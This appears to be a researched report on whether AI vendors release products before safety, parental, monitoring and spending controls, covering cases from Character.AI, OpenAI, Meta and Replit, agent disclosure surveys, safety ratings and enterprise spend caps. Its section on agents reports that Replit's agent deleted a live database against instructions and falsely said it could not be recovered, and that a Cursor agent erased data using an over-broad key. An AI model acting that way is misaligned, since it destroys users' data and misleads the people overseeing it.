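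In October 2025 Character.AI went much further and said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. About a tenth of its 20 million users would lose its main feature, and probably more, because that estimate relies on the ages users gave. The company conceded that better filters might not be enough, saying it had received questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

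The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and advised him on how to end his life, though it had also pointed him to sources of help. By 2 September, OpenAI had promised to add parental controls to ChatGPT within the month. eWeek's *OpenAI Will Add Parental Controls to ChatGPT This Month* reports that the company had already been working on safeguards, so the lawsuit may have sped up the controls without being the only reason for them.

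ChatGPT's parental controls let a parent set hours when it is unavailable and turn off voice, memory or image generation. Linking the parent's and teenager's accounts also reduces the teenager's exposure to graphic content and romantic role-play. If OpenAI's systems detect signs of self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025). The main weakness is that the teenager has to accept the link and can later remove it, although the parent is then notified. In response, OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages and apply the teenage settings automatically (OpenAI, *Building towards age prediction*, 2025), and it began doing so in January 2026.

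Meta's controls are harder to date because the company replaced a planned control with a blanket restriction. On 17 October 2025, it announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. The announcement came two months after a news report that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to CNET's *Parents Soon Can Block Their Kids from Interacting with AI Chatbots* (2025). Parents could already see whether their teenagers were chatting with AI characters and limit total time in the app to as little as 15 minutes a day, according to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025).

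Before releasing the new switch, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether. A spokesperson said the company was developing new characters and did not want to build the parental controls twice, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico over whether Meta had exposed children to sexual exploitation. Both the trial and the wish to avoid duplicate work could have been reasons for the pause.

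Teenagers kept access to Meta's general assistant. In April 2026, parents using Meta's supervision tools got a list of the topics their teenager had raised with it over the past seven days (Meta, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). In July, Meta announced alerts for parents about conversations that suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). The separate Meta AI app got the topics list only in October (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Meta had announced plans for the list a year earlier, so discovering a need for it explains little of the last part of the delay.

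### Agents that delete live data

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs software for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing it, after he had told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune (2025)). Lemkin's company, SaaStr, said the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters.

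The agent could do this because Replit used one database for both testing and live customers. Professional developers normally keep the two apart so that a mistake during testing can't affect real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating the databases that weekend. The agent now works on the test database, and published apps use a separate one.

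The damage was less serious than it first seemed. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had falsely told him that he could not, and The Stack considered the affair overblown. But a customer who believed the agent might have given up on the data, so the backup was a poor substitute for keeping the development and production databases separate.

A similar deletion in April 2026 involved several companies' products. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted by a small software firm's founder as lifeof_jer, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the firm's live database and its attached backups in nine seconds. The agent sent a single command to Railway, which hosted the data. By the founder's account, it had found an access key that was meant for managing web addresses but also allowed deletion. Amazon's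 cloud customers had the same problem with keys before 2010. Railway's chief executive said that the company had recovered the data and changed the command so that deletions no longer take effect immediately.

Replit's fix would not have prevented this, because an agent can do whatever its keys allow on other companies' systems. Cursor could ask for approval before destructive commands, but Railway was better placed to protect the data because it could delay a deletion no matter which tool requested it.

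### Models that developers held back

Developers have also restricted releases before anything went wrong, in some cases years before ChatGPT existed.

| Release | Restriction | Purpose | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Smaller versions first | To prevent fake news, spam and impersonation | Almost 9 months, to November 2019 |
| GPT-3 | Waiting list; review of each application before launch | To prevent harmful uses by developers | 17 months for the waiting list; reviews ended in March 2023 |
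| DALL·E 2 | Waiting list; block on uploaded photos of faces | To prevent faked images of real people | Less than 6 months, to September 2022 |
| GPT-4 | Testing before public release | To find and reduce harmful outputs | About 7 months, to March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access for selected organisations | To let defenders fix software flaws first | From April 2026, with no planned general release |

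OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, in February 2019 but published only the smallest version. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 5 November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how extremists might use it. Mistakes in publishing a model are hard to reverse because others can keep copies.

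By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The restriction might have worked, or the model might never have been very dangerous. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full-size model in August, which suggests delay alone could not have stopped a determined group from getting one. The staged release did give researchers several months to study the smaller models first.

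When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and gave developers remote access. Before developers could open their applications to the public, OpenAI reviewed who would use them, how open-ended they were and how the developer would handle misuse. In 2021 it told Jason Rohrer, a programmer whose chatbot could imitate a dead relative, to add a content filter and monitor conversations. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI cut off his access. OpenAI ended these reviews in March 2023, on the day it opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers, and said that improved automated monitoring had made this possible. Automated monitoring can cover far more applications than human reviewers, but it acts after a product has reached users.

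OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months before releasing it, a well-known counterexample to the claim that AI companies release first and test later. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it under the name GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, including advice on weapons and cyberattacks. By OpenAI's measure, the released model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content.

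However, the Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4, and members of the public had been using it for five weeks by then. Microsoft had begun testing GPT-4 in late summer 2022, and then ran several rounds of tests on the chatbot itself. Those months of testing may well have prevented worse harm, but they didn't make the chatbot reliable in long conversations, and it still produced some of the most notorious replies of 2023.

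The most restrictive release of 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that the company did not plan to make this version generally available. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. A week later OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security questions, only to vetted security professionals. Later in April, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos through a contractor's system.

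Restricting access also has commercial advantages, because it saves computing capacity and makes a model seem more impressive. But Anthropic gave up sales to most of its customers by restricting access, which is better evidence of real concern than a statement would be.

### Do model safeguards come first and controls for other people later?

The cases partly support the hypothesis that vendors release model-level safeguards with the product but add controls for parents, administrators and other third parties only after an incident.

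Nearly every product in the first table had trained refusals or filters at launch, and in the restricted releases, developers delayed entire models because they feared misuse. Grok is the main exception. In late December 2025, the social network X, which shares an owner with Grok's developer, xAI, let users edit any posted picture with the chatbot. People used it to produce sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photos. X first limited image generation to paying users, which did nothing to protect the people in the photos, and on 14 January said it had blocked such edits for everyone. This block was a model-level safeguard that should have been in place when the feature launched.

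Apart from Sora, the products for teenagers got their safety controls after launch. OpenAI launched the Sora app one day after ChatGPT's parental controls, and parents could use the same linked account for both. From the start, they could turn off direct messages and personalised recommendations in Sora. OpenAI had just built the account links, so adding Sora's settings probably took little work. But Meta took six months to extend its topics list from its other apps to the Meta AI app, which shows that a company can have the technology and still be slow to apply it.

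Administrator controls do not fit well with the pattern of adding safety features after an incident. ChatGPT Enterprise launched with an administrators' console and the cloud version of Codex launched with a network block, though no incident had prompted either. Business customers can ask for such features before they sign a contract, while parents may not know that their teenager uses the product.

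Whether a control came late seems to depend more on whom it protects than on where it sits in the product. In seven of the nine rows of the first table, the late control protects minors or people who weren't using the product, such as the women in the photos edited with Grok. Sora launched with consent rules for living people but left the dead largely unprotected. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. only after users had made demeaning ones and King's estate had complained. In the other two rows, Bing and Replit, the late control mainly protected ordinary users.

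### Can a company learn about harm only by releasing the product?

Developers have a serious argument for releasing products before they know every risk, because users behave in more ways than testers can imagine and some faults are too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A company that runs 5,000 test conversations has about a 5% chance of seeing it. If a million people then have one conversation a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day. On this view, a company should release a product to a few people, watch what happens, fix the problems and then release it more widely.

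OpenAI and Microsoft both learned of some uses of their products only after launch. Before releasing GPT-3, OpenAI worried most about political disinformation. In 2022 it reported that it had found a much wider range of misuse, some of it unanticipated, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. After the new Bing's first week, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that people were using the chatbot for social entertainment, which it had not fully envisioned.

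Developers mention the drawback of this argument less often. In the example above, ten people a day encounter the fault before the company fixes it. That may be acceptable if the fault is a rude reply and the users know they are testing something, but it is much harder to accept if the users are children or the harm is permanent. The argument also assumes that the release is gradual, but ChatGPT was open to the public from its first day and had an estimated 100 million users two months later.

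Critics reply that many of these harms were predictable. TechRadar's *We're entering a new age of AI moderation* calls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "the king of Launch Fast and Clean Up Later". The article also says that almost nobody building these systems knows before launch how people will interact with them, which is similar to the developers' own defence. The criticism is fair only where the developer had reason to expect the particular harm, which varies by case.

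Microsoft has the best claim to have learned from release. It said that long sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and that it was running a limited preview to discover them. Within ten days it shortened sessions, which was a simple, reversible fix. Microsoft has a weaker claim to have learned about the chatbot's hostility this way. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) notes that a user in India had complained about the same kind of rude replies on 23 November 2022. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Parakhin at first said there had been no such complaints, then acknowledged that the team had missed some. The Star (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix such responses. The company therefore knew that the chatbot could turn hostile,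 but may not have known how much long sessions contributed.

OpenAI had reason to know about the risks to teenagers before it added parental controls to ChatGPT. In 2021, it treated open-ended companion chatbots as risky and required Rohrer to monitor conversations. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority complained that ChatGPT had no way to check users' ages. Snapchat let parents turn off its chatbot in January 2024, 20 months before ChatGPT had parental controls, so the feature was possible. The first lawsuit over Setzer's death came six months before Raine died.

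On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A similar problem had appeared in February 2023, when long conversations undermined the intended behaviour of Bing's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's model. OpenAI had enough warning to build parental controls much earlier, though it might reasonably have failed to predict how many people would confide in ChatGPT. The controls might not have saved Raine, because he would have had to accept a link to a parent's account and OpenAI's systems would have had to recognise the danger.

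The defence is even weaker for Character.AI, which was designed for emotional role-play and had many young users. A company that offers teenagers an artificial romantic partner doesn't need millions of conversations to suspect that some will become too attached. Character.AI might have needed experience to learn that content filters were not enough, but it didn't end open-ended chat for minors until 13 months after the first lawsuit.

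Court documents suggest that staff at Meta foresaw the harm. Safety staff had warned that the company's chatbot companions were capable of sexual interactions before Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved access for minors, according to the filing described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the AI group's leaders resisted (Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*). Storyboard18 dates the exchanges about these controls to March 2024, 19 months before Meta announced them. The documents come from one side of a lawsuit, and Meta says that New Mexico's attorney general chose them selectively and misrepresented its decisions.

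A 76-year-old man in New Jersey died in March 2025 after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a real woman. ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*, written in October 2025, overlooked his death when it found no tragic outcomes from Meta's AI. No comparable death of a teenager was known, so Meta's restrictions on minors were not a response to one.

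Replit's failure was predictable too, because separate test and live databases were standard practice long before AI agents. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a Replit customer discovers that new users who sign up in the test version also appear in the live database. By January 2025, six months before Lemkin lost data, customers were asking how to separate the two databases, and some said they were afraid to let the agent make changes. Replit may have been keeping the product simple for beginners, but beginners were the least likely to know that they needed a second database. SaaStr said it never imagined that the test and live databases were the same.

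Grok's failure may have been the easiest to predict. Websites that remove clothing from photos had been notorious for years. More than three years before X released its editing feature, OpenAI had rejected uploaded photos of faces in DALL·E 2 until it had better safeguards. Its competitors' experience or a few hours of testing could have taught xAI nearly everything it learned by releasing the feature to everyone.

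## How many AI agents on the market document their safety and monitoring?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to normal practice than the products in the previous section, most of which became known through a failure. The researchers chose 30 widely used AI agents by fixed criteria and recorded what each developer had made public by the end of 2025. Of 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Monitoring and stop controls were more common. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Twelve gave users either no record of their usage or only a notice when they reached a rate limit.

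These figures cover what vendors had disclosed on a single date. Without knowing when vendors added each control, nobody can calculate how far the controls lagged behind the product's release. Vendors may also have controls they haven't documented.

### How the researchers chose and assessed the agents

The researchers began with 95 candidates, which they found mainly by asking AI research tools and then checked against existing lists. To qualify, an agent had to pursue broad goals with little supervision, carry out at least three steps with tools on its own, and change things in the world. It also had to be significant, meaning that it was popular or that its developer was worth at least $1 billion or had joined one of several industry groups or safety agreements. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming skills, which ruled out more specialised agents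 such as GitHub Copilot.

The final list contained 12 chat applications, 13 enterprise platforms for automating business tasks, and five agents that operate a browser or device. None of the selection criteria concerned past incidents, so the list isn't biased toward known failures. It does favour large companies, which have more staff to write documentation, and developers that have signed safety agreements, so the market as a whole may well disclose less than these agents' developers do.

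For each agent, the team filled in 45 fields, from its price to its emergency stop, and a second researcher checked every entry. They used websites, manuals, demos and published papers, but did not test how the agents behaved. In December 2025 they sent each developer a draft and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% responded, and only four of 30 offered substantive comments, so few developers corrected or confirmed the findings. The four weeks included Christmas and New Year, which probably lowered the response rate.

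Eight of the 45 fields concern safety:

- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing
- the types of risk tested
- internal test results
- outside testing
- benchmark scores
- schemes for reporting flaws
- known incidents

More than half of these entries (56%) were blank, compared with about 8% of entries in all other fields. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since a company always publishes its product's name and usually its price. But it shows that these developers could document their products when they wanted to.

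The number of completed fields doesn't measure how safe an agent is, because one field covers known incidents and security concerns. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and one of those entries described an espionage campaign that had used it. Manus, a general-purpose agent, had information in only one field, presumably the one for incidents, since it was among the eight agents with known incidents or security concerns. A blank in that field could mean that an agent has had no incidents.

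### What users can see and stop

| Feature | Agents with it documented, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Scheme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Sandbox or other isolation | 9 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| Developer's own safety results | 5 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The 135 blanks cover only the eight safety fields, which do not include monitoring or stop controls. Ten agents had detailed records, and another six showed a summary of their reasoning. For many enterprise platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers could monitor individual tasks. This gap is more serious than it would be for a chatbot, because a new email or database change can start these agents when nobody is watching.

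Four autonomous agents had no documented stop mechanism: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, customers can stop an agent only by stopping all of them or withdrawing the whole deployment. If one of a company's ten agents were sending out wrong invoices, the company would have to stop the other nine as well.

Users of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, could not easily intervene once it had started a task, whereas ChatGPT agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Five agents had a mode that let users watch critical actions live.

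### Why enterprise agents disclosed the least

| Type of agent | Blank safety entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat | 42 of 96 | 44% |

Enterprise vendors tend to treat safety as data security and compliance. They publish certificates such as SOC 2, which do not cover whether an agent might delete the wrong records. They also leave much of the protection to customers. For seven of the 13 enterprise platforms, vendors described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandboxing.

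HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates, had useful controls but poor documentation. By default, its agents ask for approval before acting, and they work mainly inside the company's own databases, which limits the damage they can do. HubSpot had the product tested for security weaknesses but published neither the methods nor the results.

Vendors can reasonably say that they can't test every agent a customer might build. Large customers may also see test reports privately before signing a contract, and a survey of public documents would miss those. But neither point explains why a vendor would not publish tests of its own templates, or instructions for stopping an agent.

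The best-documented chat agents came from companies that make their own models and already publish safety reports on them. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported most consistently. Manus and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had the least information, with only one field filled in for each. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, though the researchers warn that the others may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

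The companies that critics name most often disclosed the most about their agents, and smaller or less famous vendors disclosed much less, so a single verdict on AI vendors would hide real differences. The large companies still had the failures described earlier. OpenAI, for example, had been publishing system cards for more than two years before it gave parents any controls.

### Missing and late system cards

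Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, two or four had their own system card, depending on how strictly the term is defined, and at least 26 had none. They list four in their main findings: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study, they say that only ChatGPT agent and the Google product have one, probably because the other two are borderline. Their entry for Claude Code relies on the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents, and OpenAI first documented Codex in an addendum to a model's card.

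A model's card is a poor substitute for documentation of the agent because the same model can behave differently once it has tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which models complied with harmful requests more often as agents than as chatbots. An agent's permissions also matter. Customers could not have learned from a card for the model behind Replit's agent that their test and live databases were the same.

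Cards for models have sometimes been late or missing as well. Four releases from 2025 drew particular criticism.

| Release | Date | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card; some test results on 14 May | 30 days for the results |
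| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 6 weeks |

OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the model introduced no new ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3. OpenAI released o3, a stronger model, two days later with a system card. Evidently, the company could produce a card on time and had decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need one.

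That reasoning makes sense if a card is meant to report new dangers. It is less convincing for developers who were about to build products on GPT-4.1. They would have wanted to know how often it gave harmful answers and how often attempts to get around its training succeeded. OpenAI had run its standard safety tests, and it published some of the results a month later, on the day it added the model to ChatGPT.

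Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that documentation would follow. But within days of the launch, anyone could use the model for free. The first model card was short, and Google published a fuller one later in April, before the model became generally available in June. As with Amazon's EC2, the length of the delay depends on whether a product with a cautious label counts as released, though the label made little difference to people already using it.

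These four are known because they were late. OpenAI published system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 on the day it released them, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 4. In 2025, leading developers usually published on time but made exceptions when they judged a release minor or provisional, and nobody outside the company took part in that judgement.

### Transparency and safety ratings in 2026

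The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine AI companies. Seven outside experts graded them in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in the two areas most relevant to testing and disclosure.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
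| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The overall grades are weak evidence about whether vendors release products before their controls, because they also reflect military contracts, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling future systems. The findings on risk assessment are more relevant. No company had run a controlled trial of whether the flagship model under review made people better at causing harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after a period of "broad internal use".

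Like the survey of agents, the index is limited because companies control most of the evidence. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the graders share its concerns. Less worried graders might have been more generous, though they would have found little to praise in companies that publish almost nothing.

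Mistral, which came last, objected that the approach penalises open models. It said customers can download and modify its models, so they can build the safety controls they need. This resembles the enterprise platforms' defence and has the same weakness, since it depends on customers knowing what to build. Customers of open models may also have more work to do. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker of how models behave as agents, which found large differences in December 2026 and the worst results among open models. Behaviour is better evidence of safety than documentation, but testing a model doesn't cover the approval steps and stop buttons of the product around it.

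*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including their training data, safety tests and what they know about how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of the fall may come from changes in the index, which had new questions and new companies. Every company also submitted its own report in 2024, whereas the researchers had to gather the information for six of them in 2025. But some companies had stopped publishing facts that they used to disclose, which a change of method can't explain.

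Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

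IBM's result contrasts with the survey of agents, where its watsonx platform was one of the four agents without a documented way to stop them. Both assessments date from December 2025. A company can apparently be very open about how it built a model and still not give customers basic instructions for the product that runs on it, so buyers can't use the first score to judge the product's documentation.

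Information about what happens after release was still incomplete in 2026. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews what 13 model providers had published. It found that the public knew more than ever about how people use AI, but not how common serious incidents and other harms were. The leading companies had made moderate progress on reporting incidents, and the rest had made only limited progress. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, so it has no obvious reason to judge them harshly.

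None of these ratings repeats the count of agents, and some of the December 2025 figures will have changed in the year since. The *Singapore Consensus*, published in August 2026, still describes agents as generally lacking transparency and standard safety practices, but it draws partly on the work of Staufer and colleagues, so it is not fully independent evidence that the problem persisted.

### Research before and after release

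Companies' published research also covers models before release much more than products in use. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and on testing them, and most of that testing was before release.

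Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in real use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After an adjustment for shared authorship, only 4% of the companies' papers mentioned them. The figure for universities was 6%, so they neglected these risks too. But academics have a better excuse, because they lack the companies' access to records of how millions of people use a chatbot.

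Most of the companies' safety research concerns the stage before launch, which is evidence against the claim that they ignore safety until after launch. They also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, at 16% against 12%. A more accurate criticism is that they have published little about how well their protections work once the public is using them. The researchers found only four papers, from companies and universities together, on systems that moderate or filter model output, although nearly every chatbot relies on such systems.

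The study probably understates what companies know. It left out system cards and could not include research that companies kept private. OpenAI, for example, regularly publishes reports on malicious uses it has detected and stopped, and the Future of Life Institute gives it credit for them. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words. Strauss and colleagues found no research on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, but in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's public release, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial on almost exactly that subject. They assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks and measured loneliness and emotional dependence. The people who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though the trial could not establish that heavy use was the cause.

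## When could customers see and cap their use of AI?

Business customers could usually see how much AI their staff used well before they could limit it. ChatGPT Enterprise launched with a usage dashboard, but administrators could not set credit limits for groups of staff until early 2026. Staff had no shared credits to spend until June 2025, so the lack of limits is hard to justify only after that date. GitHub, Microsoft's software development subsidiary, began charging for heavy use of its coding assistant that same month and offered a spending limit from the first day.

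### ChatGPT Enterprise, 2023 to 2026

In 2025, OpenAI replaced the dashboard it had offered at launch. It opened the new one as a public beta on 31 March and released it fully on 8 May, promising more comprehensive data than "the original analytics tab". Administrators could track adoption and see which tools their staff used most. Dating the start of monitoring from this announcement would overstate the lag by 19 months.

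After OpenAI introduced shared credits on 4 June 2025, administrators got two indirect ways to save them. From 17 July they could create roles with different permissions, which let them limit a feature that used many credits to certain groups. From 3 October they could have ChatGPT send harder questions to a smaller reasoning model. Messages that ChatGPT automatically routes to a small model use no credits, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. Neither measure let administrators cap an employee's use at, say, 500 credits a month.

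OpenAI's role limits of early 2026 applied to each user's weekly spending, and the workspace's owner could choose between a hard cap and an alert to administrators. OpenAI recommended alerts for companies still adopting AI and hard caps "only in exceptional cases", saying that strict caps can discourage experimentation.

Owners could also disable these caps by accident. An employee with several roles got the highest limit among them, so one test role without a limit removed that employee's cap. Employees could not see their limits and got no warning before they reached one.

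OpenAI's recommended limits allowed for very uneven use. In its example, 100 employees share 40,000 credits a month, or 100 credits per person per week. OpenAI considers a weekly limit of 400 credits per person safe for this company. Ten heavy users reach the limit, 40 typical users use 120 credits each and 50 light users use 20 each. Together they use 9,800 credits a week, so the pool lasts the month. But if all 100 people reached the limit, they would use up the month's credits in a week. A limit this high stops one person from using far too many credits but does little to protect the pool from a general rise in use.

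The release of 18 June 2026 fixed some of these faults. It let administrators break down credit use by person, product and model, and let employees see their own use and ask for more credits, explaining what they were working on (OpenAI). An individual's limit now takes priority over a group's, and a group's over the workspace default. Someone in several groups still gets the highest group limit, though. In September OpenAI let administrators delegate setting limits to group managers.

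Some customers face the same problem again under a new kind of contract. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Enterprise token-based pricing)* replaces credits with prices in dollars per million tokens for eligible Enterprise agreements. These customers can cap their spending with a monthly budget, but OpenAI warns that a customer's old limit on spending beyond its credit pool does not turn into a dollar budget. A company that had such a limit would have no cap for the whole workspace after the switch until someone set a new one.

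### GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code

The table compares ChatGPT Enterprise with three other products that companies buy for their staff. GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code help programmers, and Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and other office software.

| Product and launch | Usage data for administrators | Spending limits | Measure of output |
|---|---|---|---|
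| ChatGPT Enterprise, August 2023 | At launch; new dashboard in March 2025 | By role in early 2026; by group and person in June 2026 | Surveys of users, March 2026; accepted lines of code, May 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot for Business, December 2022 | April 2024; dashboard in October 2025 | June 2025 | Accepted lines of code, April 2024 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, November 2023 | Dashboard preview at about the time of launch | Budget alerts for metered agents, January 2025 | Estimated hours of assistance, 2024 |
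| Claude Code, February 2025 | Dashboard in July 2025 | For groups of API users at launch; for individuals in August 2025 | Accepted lines of code, July 2025 |

When GitHub (2022) launched Copilot for Business at $19 per user per month, administrators could assign licences and set policies for the whole organisation. More than 16 months later, GitHub (2024) began a public beta of the Copilot Metrics API, which let customers' own software collect daily figures on active users and on lines of code suggested and accepted. GitHub (2024) made the full release in October that year.

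Companies had to process these figures themselves or use a free open-source viewer. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics dashboard and API in public preview* (2025) announced a ready-made dashboard for enterprise customers, but it was off by default for most of them. GitHub's *Organization-level Copilot usage metrics dashboard available in public preview* (2026) announced one for small teams in February 2026, three years and two months after the launch.

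GitHub took more care over spending. In 2025 it planned to limit "premium requests", its unit for use of the more advanced models, and to charge for any beyond a monthly allowance. GitHub's *Enforcement of Copilot premium request limits coming soon* (2025) announced a delay so that the company could first "improve visibility and controls". Customers began to see their usage in late May, and charging began on 18 June. The default spending limit was $0, so customers could not be charged for extra requests unless they chose to allow it (GitHub (2025)).

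Two months later GitHub weakened this protection for businesses by replacing the automatic $0 budget with a setting that allowed extra charges by default (GitHub's *Premium request overage policy is generally available for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2025)). Existing customers kept their $0 budgets for a few months, and GitHub promised to email them when it removed the budgets. After 2 December, customers who wanted to keep blocking extra charges had to make sure the new setting was "Disabled" (GitHub's *Upcoming removal of Copilot premium request $0 budgets* (2025)). Individual subscribers kept the $0 default. GitHub may have judged that companies disliked interruptions more than modest extra charges, but a business that ignored the email could lose a cap it had relied on.

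Microsoft 365 Copilot launched for large companies at a flat $30 per user per month, so heavy use could not raise the bill. In January 2025, Microsoft added the option to pay for agents by the amount used, billed through its cloud service, Azure. An ordinary Azure budget sends notifications but does not stop usage.

Claude Code had the shortest lag. At first its users paid for tokens through Anthropic's existing service for developers, which already let customers set spending limits for groups of users. In August 2025 Anthropic added Claude Code to its business plans, with an option to pay for use beyond the included amount, and introduced spending caps for organisations and individual users the same day. Anthropic could build on its existing billing system, whereas OpenAI was changing a product it had sold as unlimited.

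### How a spend alert differs from a spend cap

Unlike a cap, a spend alert works only if someone reads it and acts. Suppose an agent in London gets stuck in a loop at 6 p.m. on Friday 30 October 2026 and spends $50 an hour until its owner returns at 6 a.m. on Monday. Assume nothing else counts toward the threshold.

| Control | When the agent stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Monday, 6 a.m. | $3,000 |
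| $500 alert that nobody reads | Monday, 6 a.m. | $3,000 |
| $500 alert that the owner acts on at 9 a.m. on Saturday | Saturday, 9 a.m. | $750 |
| $500 cap | Saturday, 4 a.m. | About $500 |

Ten such agents running at once would spend $500 within the first hour. An owner who acted on the alert at 9 a.m. on Saturday would owe $7,500, while a shared cap would still hold the cost to about $500.

Alerts can also arrive too late to help. Under the role limits of early 2026, OpenAI emailed alerts to administrators once a week. If an email went out on Friday afternoon, administrators would not learn about overspending that weekend until the next week's email.

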